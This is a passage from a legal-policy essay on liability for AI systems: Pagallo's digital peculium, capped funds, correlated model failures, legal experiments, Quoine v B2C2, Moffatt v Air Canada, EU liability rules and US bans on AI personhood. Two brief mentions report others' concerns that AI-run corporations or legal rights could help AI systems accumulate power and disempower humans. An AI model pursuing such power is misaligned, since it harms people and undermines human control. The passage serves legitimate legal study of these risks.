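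Zucca's other main problem is that many AI entities run on the same model. Suppose a faulty update makes all 100 robots misjudge kerbs on the same morning, and each causes 50,000 euros of damage. The total is 5 million, but the funds hold only 1 million however the company has divided them, so 4 million goes unpaid. Insurance normally works because only a few customers have accidents at any one time. An insurer that covered fifty such fleets, all using the same model, could face claims from all fifty at once.

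The delivery company can do little to prevent a defect in a model that someone else built. The developer can do more, but according to Zucca, current liability rules make developers pay for only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. For developers to take the right amount of care, they would have to bear nearly all the loss that the users of their models cannot pay, or nearly all of the 4 million in the example. If nobody could observe how much safety work a developer did, the developer would have to bear the full 5 million.

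Zucca compares this with the rule for securitisations, under which a lender that packages loans and sells them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk. That rule has a different purpose, but 5% of the unpaid 4 million would be only 200,000 euros. Capital rules borrowed from insurance might not help much either. They require enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving the year, or enough for roughly all but the worst year in 200. A failure rarer than that can fall outside the calculation, so a developer who made such a failure even less likely would gain almost nothing.

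Zucca leaves open the possibility that limited liability for AI could work. The law could add together the liabilities of entities under common control, which would undo the split in the example. It could also make developers liable for defects in their models, require them to hold capital against that liability, and judge capital rules partly by the incentives they create. The analysis is theoretical, but the part about splitting assumes little more than that entities are cheap to create and that owners prefer to keep their money.

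### A shield without the word "person"

In the example, the rule that victims could not sue the company was enough to leave them unpaid, whether or not the fund or the robots were legal persons. If a digital *peculium* caps the owner's liability, it brings back the shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared, whatever lawmakers call it. Pagallo can hardly call the cap accidental, because he says that owners should not be ruined by their robots' decisions. He also wants to protect the people who deal with the robots, but when a loss is larger than the fund, either they or the owner must bear the rest.

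Without a cap on the owner's liability, the fund pays first, much like insurance, and the owner is liable for the rest. The owner is then no longer shielded, but most of the reason for a new legal status is gone too. Chesterman similarly argues that if a central fund paid the debts of AI persons, the arrangement would be closer to compulsory insurance and their personality would be "a mere formality".

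A cap on liability is easier to defend in contracts than in accidents. A lemon seller could look up the purchasing program in a register, see that its fund held 1 million euros, and refuse a larger order or charge more for the risk. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to negotiate beforehand. Pagallo's proposal is therefore more plausible for trading programs than for driverless cars, which he chose as his main example.

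Waltermann gives Pagallo some support, calling it a misconception that holding an AI system responsible would always let people escape responsibility, because the law can hold more than one party responsible for the same harm. Under the *Principles of European Tort Law*, a set of non-binding guidelines, a victim can sometimes claim the full amount from any one of several liable parties, though never more than the total loss. If the fund and the delivery company were both liable in this way for the 1.5 million, the victims could collect 700,000 from the fund and 800,000 from the company.

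This shows that making an AI system legally responsible need not shield the people behind it from liability. But rules on joint liability apply only to parties who are already liable for some other reason. Waltermann notes that under German law the operator of a software agent may owe nothing for a broken contract if the operator breached no duty. Lawmakers would first have to make the operator liable, perhaps without fault. The victim could then sue the operator even if the AI system had no special status.

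### Companies with no humans in them

Joint liability also needs a human or an ordinary company to share it, and an AI system that runs its own company might have neither. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report that Delaware is exploring a single-member entity, similar to a limited liability company, run entirely by an AI agent. They argue that this would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation, and that machine-only corporations are a slippery slope towards AI systems that disempower humans. They want the law to require that AI systems be registered and under human control, and that courts be able to read and understand their decisions, so that nobody can use the systems to avoid liability.

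*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) presents companies of this kind as less of a concern, because a state can dissolve any company it has created, including one run by an AI system. This is a fair answer to the fear that corporate rights for AI would be legally irreversible. But dissolving a company does not recover money that has already left its account, and a state might hesitate to dissolve one that many people depend on.

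Hoel and Aguirre's proposals overlap with Pagallo's more than their title suggests. Both sides want registers, and a digital *peculium* for a fleet with a human owner would be compatible with human control. They disagree about AI systems that have no owner and trade with their own money. Pagallo's definition of an accountable agent permits such systems because it covers agents acting "in their own interest". A system like this could run out of money and leave its creditors with nobody else to sue.

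## Is the question empirical? Legal experiments and the law since 2018

Pagallo says little about who pays when a fund runs dry, but he does say how lawmakers should find out whether such funds are a good idea. Whether the law should treat AI systems as accountable agents is, for Pagallo, "an empirical issue" that calls for tests. He ends with three recommendations:

1. In the medium term, lawmakers should skip any plan to give AI systems full legal personhood.
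2. They should take seriously new forms of accountability for AI systems in contract and tort law, such as the digital *peculium*.
3. They should test these forms through legal experiments, and in more fields than the few where governments already experiment.

Pagallo's argument starts from a lack of data. Without knowing how often a new kind of robot causes accidents, insurers cannot set premiums and lawmakers cannot decide how big a fund should be. Strict rules made in advance may prevent anyone from collecting that data. He thinks the Italian civil aviation authority's detailed rules and prohibitions on drones had this effect. But he also finds it unacceptable to release robots and, in the words of a study sponsored by the US Navy, "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk".

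### How a trial is supposed to produce a rule

Pagallo borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules govern conduct, such as the rules that drivers must stop at red lights and that manufacturers must pay for the damage their defective heaters cause. Secondary rules are about the primary ones. They determine what counts as law, who decides disputes, and how a legislature can make, amend or repeal a rule. Pagallo is interested in this last kind, the rules of change, because lawmakers can use them to try out a primary rule before adopting it everywhere.

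To test the digital *peculium*, Parliament could let one city license a driverless taxi service with a fund to pay claims. The city would record every accident, claim and payment for three years. Parliament would then extend the rule to the whole country, amend it or drop it.

Pagallo's model is Japan, which set up special zones (*tokku*) for testing robots. The Fukuoka zone, created in 2003, dealt with road traffic law, and the Tsukuba zone, created in 2011, dealt with safety governance and tax. Ordinary people could encounter the robots there, while officials worked through permits, insurance and consent to the use of personal data. A national rule followed in April 2023, when Japanese traffic law began allowing remotely operated delivery robots to use pavements if the operator notifies the local authorities.

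Pagallo's American model for legal experiments is competition between states. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory for the rest of the country. He was dissenting, and the Supreme Court struck down the experiment, Oklahoma's licensing of ice sellers. Nevada authorised driverless cars on public roads in June 2011. Seven states had such laws by 2016, and 21 states and the District of Columbia had them by February 2018.

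Pagallo concedes that competition between states has three limits. A manufacturer that sells everywhere may build for the strictest state, as internet companies did with data protection, which would leave little to compare. The rules may fragment. And the competition is only provisional, since its purpose is to show what the national rule should be.

Later events complicated the third limit. When Pagallo wrote, the House of Representatives had passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a federal framework covering safety, cybersecurity and privacy in driverless cars, and he left open what the Senate would do. A Senate committee approved a separate bill, but the full Senate never voted on it, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. Members of Congress have introduced new versions since, including one in 2026. After more than seven years, competition had not produced the federal framework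 that Pagallo thought it was leading to.

### Did anyone test a legal status?

Most of these trials tested machines, while humans and companies stayed liable as before. Nevada and California, for example, require a company to show 5 million dollars in insurance or similar security before it tests a driverless car on public roads. Like a *peculium*, this money is available to victims, but the company itself owes any damages, including those above 5 million dollars.

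The same is true of the EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one by 2 August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but remains liable for any damage to third parties. A sandbox can therefore show whether a delivery robot is safe on a crowded pavement, but not whether a fund attached to the robot would serve an injured pedestrian better than a claim against the company.

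Some American traffic laws come closer to what Pagallo wants. Under a Texas statute of 2017, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator for traffic law. Under a Tennessee statute of the same year, a court deciding whether the vehicle's owner is liable treats the system itself as the driver, provided it was fully engaged and properly used. Tennessee gave a machine a legal role without making it a person. But it attached no fund to the machine, so a victim who cannot recover damages from the owner has to seek them from the manufacturer or someone else. The two states could in principle supply the comparison Pagallo needs, at least on who counts as the driver.

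Pagallo calls the question empirical but does not say what result would count against accountable agency, which leaves the claim with little content. A fair trial would compare two similar cities, one where the company that runs the taxis is liable and insured, and one where victims claim from a fund attached to the taxis. Accountable agency would fail the test if victims in the second city waited as long for their money and recovered less of it, or if accidents rose because the company had less to lose. It would also fail if the results were the same, because the new status would then be unnecessary.

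Even this trial would probably miss the worst cases. Suppose each fleet has a 1 in 200 chance per year of a failure big enough to empty its fund. A trial of ten fleets over two years gives 20 chances to see one. If the fleets fail independently, the probability of seeing none is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 90%. If they all run on the same model and fail together, there are only two chances, one per year, and the probability rises to 99%. The trial would probably end with a clean record and a recommendation to extend the scheme.

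Other parts of the question are not empirical. A city might learn from a trial that capping owners' liability doubles the number of driverless taxis and leaves one victim in fifty with unpaid medical bills. It would still have to judge whether that is a fair exchange. Pagallo already takes a side on this, because he wants to spare owners from ruin. The pedestrians in a trial zone also have not agreed to test the cap. Pagallo wants to keep the issue from being "politicized", but deciding who bears a loss is an ordinary part of politics, and better data would only make the choice clearer.

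### A contract that nobody meant to make

Pagallo also argues more directly for the middle status, on the grounds that treating AI systems as mere tools gives bad results. In his example, an AI system makes a glaring mistake about the price or the goods in a contract, and the other party must have noticed. If the system is a mere tool, the humans behind it are still bound by the contract, which he finds hard to accept.

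Many legal systems already let a business escape an automated contract if the other party knew it rested on a mistake. In 2005 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered the case of an online shop that had listed laser printers worth 3,854 Singapore dollars at 66 dollars each. Its website automatically confirmed six buyers' orders for more than a thousand printers. The court held that the contracts were void because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. The wholesaler whose program orders lemons at an absurd price would have the same defence against a seller who saw the order and realised it was a mistake.

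It is harder when both sides use a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to ask 10 bitcoin for one ether when it lacked enough market data. The exchange's software accepted that price, about 250 times the going rate, on behalf of other customers. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

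In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, but no human at B2C2 had known about them as they happened. The Court of Appeal therefore looked at what the programmer had known and believed, from writing the program up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer had not realised that trades at such prices could happen only by mistake, and by four to one it held Quoine liable for breach of contract. Lord Mance dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades, because a reasonable trader who saw them would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

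No judge in the case needed to treat the programs as more than tools. The judges disagreed about the law of mistake, and a legislature that prefers Lord Mance's answer can adopt it without giving software a new status. But the majority's method suits programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. Pagallo's worry is strongest for a purchasing program that learns and that the wholesaler bought from a developer, because there may be no programmer who ever formed a view about the price of lemons.

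The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, offered a solution in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's acts count as those of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. A further provision, which states can leave out, covers almost exactly Pagallo's case. Under it, the other party may not rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that. The wholesaler would escape the lemon contract, and the law would still treat the program as a tool. The model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, but it shows that lawmakers can fill this gap without creating accountable agents.

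In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a company suggested that its own AI system had a separate status. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The case doesn't refute Pagallo, because an accountable agent's statements could also bind the company that uses it. But Air Canada's argument is a small, real example of the liability shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared, and the tool approach dealt with it easily.

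Blycha and colleagues think a serious "legal attribution gap" remains. When AI agents from several organisations work together, current technical protocols can identify an agent and show what its software was allowed to do, but not who is legally responsible for it. This supports Pagallo's suspicion that existing arrangements let some harms go without redress. However, they propose a register that ties each AI system, as a legal object, to one or more identified persons. A victim who cannot tell whom to sue needs that information whether or not the machine has a legal status of its own.

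### The EU's choice of operators and manufacturers

Pagallo was one of the 15 members of the group that wrote *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies for the European Commission. The group concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes. One of its reasons was that relying on an electronic person's own assets would in effect cap liability.

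That fits Pagallo's first recommendation, but his second only in part. The experts wanted strict liability for those who operate risky technology in public places, and discussed compulsory insurance and compensation funds. They also proposed that a company using an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable for it as it would be for the helper. This is quite close to accountable agency, since a court would have to judge the machine's conduct, but only the company would have to pay. The report did not commit the Commission. According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer told members of the European Parliament in January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's official line.

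Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons by October 2020, when it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution asked for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems and described legal personality for the systems as unnecessary. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, as CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* explains, and would have to carry insurance. But Parliament proposed to cap their liability at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for damage to property, and several victims of one accident would have had to share the capped sum. The dispute over who bears losses above the cap therefore arises even when nobody proposes a new legal status for the machine.

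The Commission did not adopt this plan. In September 2022 it proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

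A new Product Liability Directive survived. It was adopted in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective program. In 2018 Pagallo raised, but put aside, the question of whether a machine's ability to learn could bear on whether it is defective. Under the directive it can, because a court must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, as Blycha and colleagues note. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, the court can presume one.

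EU law has therefore developed in the bottom row of Pagallo's table, the one he left out, where the machine is a source of responsibility for someone else. The new directive leaves gaps. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a wholesaler who loses money on lemons cannot claim under it. A pedestrian hit by a robot with no defect must rely on national law, which varies. Member states could fill these gaps by making operators strictly liable, as the experts suggested. EU lawmakers chose another route before anyone had tested accountable agency, so their choice does not show that it fails.

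### American bans on AI personhood

Several American states have gone beyond Pagallo's first recommendation by legislating against AI personhood. Legislators have introduced bills to do this in 12 states since 2022, and AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four laws, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Only two of the four are bans in the strict sense. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed a general definition of "person" instead. Tennessee's law of April 2026 also defines "person", and according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, it excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the term as used in the state's code. This definition is compatible with Tennessee's statute on driverless cars as long as a driver need not be a person, which is the point Pagallo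 made against the first misunderstanding.

AI was not the main target at first. The sponsor of Idaho's law, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 excluded categories, which also includes weather and astronomical objects. Later sponsors have focused on liability. In Oklahoma, a legislator named Maynard wanted to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. A Kentucky bill announced in September 2026 has a similar aim for criminal liability.

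The best argument for a ban is that courts might otherwise gradually recognise AI systems as legal persons. Ehrett (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that law develops by analogy, and that a lawyer could plausibly argue for AI personhood from the existing rights of corporations. A statutory ban would prevent this and leave the decision to elected legislators.

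In the AI Frontiers article, Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola argue that the bans do little now, since AI systems have no rights or duties anyway, and could block useful rules later. If an advanced agent needs money or computing power to pursue its goals, the threat of losing them might give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. They concede that nobody knows whether this would work, and that legal rights could help a dangerous system accumulate power. They would prefer narrow bans, for example on voting by AI systems, together with small real-world trials of limited legal status. This is close to what Pagallo proposed eight years earlier. The liability argument for bans is also weak, because, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, a ban does nothing to clarify a company's duties.

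Utah is the most interesting case because it both bars AI personhood and experiments with AI. Two laws took effect on 1 May 2024. The first, in the Utah Code, forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or any other person. The second, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, created a state office for AI policy and a "learning laboratory" in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. The office can agree to reduce a participant's fines or to give the participant time to correct a breach before any penalty. The same law bars a company accused of breaking consumer law from using the defence that its generative AI did it.

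Part of Pagallo's middle status remains possible in Utah, since the ban doesn't apply to a purchasing program whose orders bind only the wholesaler. But if the program itself owed the price, a court that enforced the debt against it would probably be recognising one of a person's obligations. The definition leaves some doubt, because "the legal rights and obligations" could mean the full set or any one of them. A later legislature could repeal the ban, but until then the learning laboratory can hardly test an AI system that is liable for its own debts.

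Such a test may come from company law instead. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. If Argentina went ahead, it would be testing legal persons, which Pagallo advised lawmakers to skip, rather than the accountable agents he wanted them to try.
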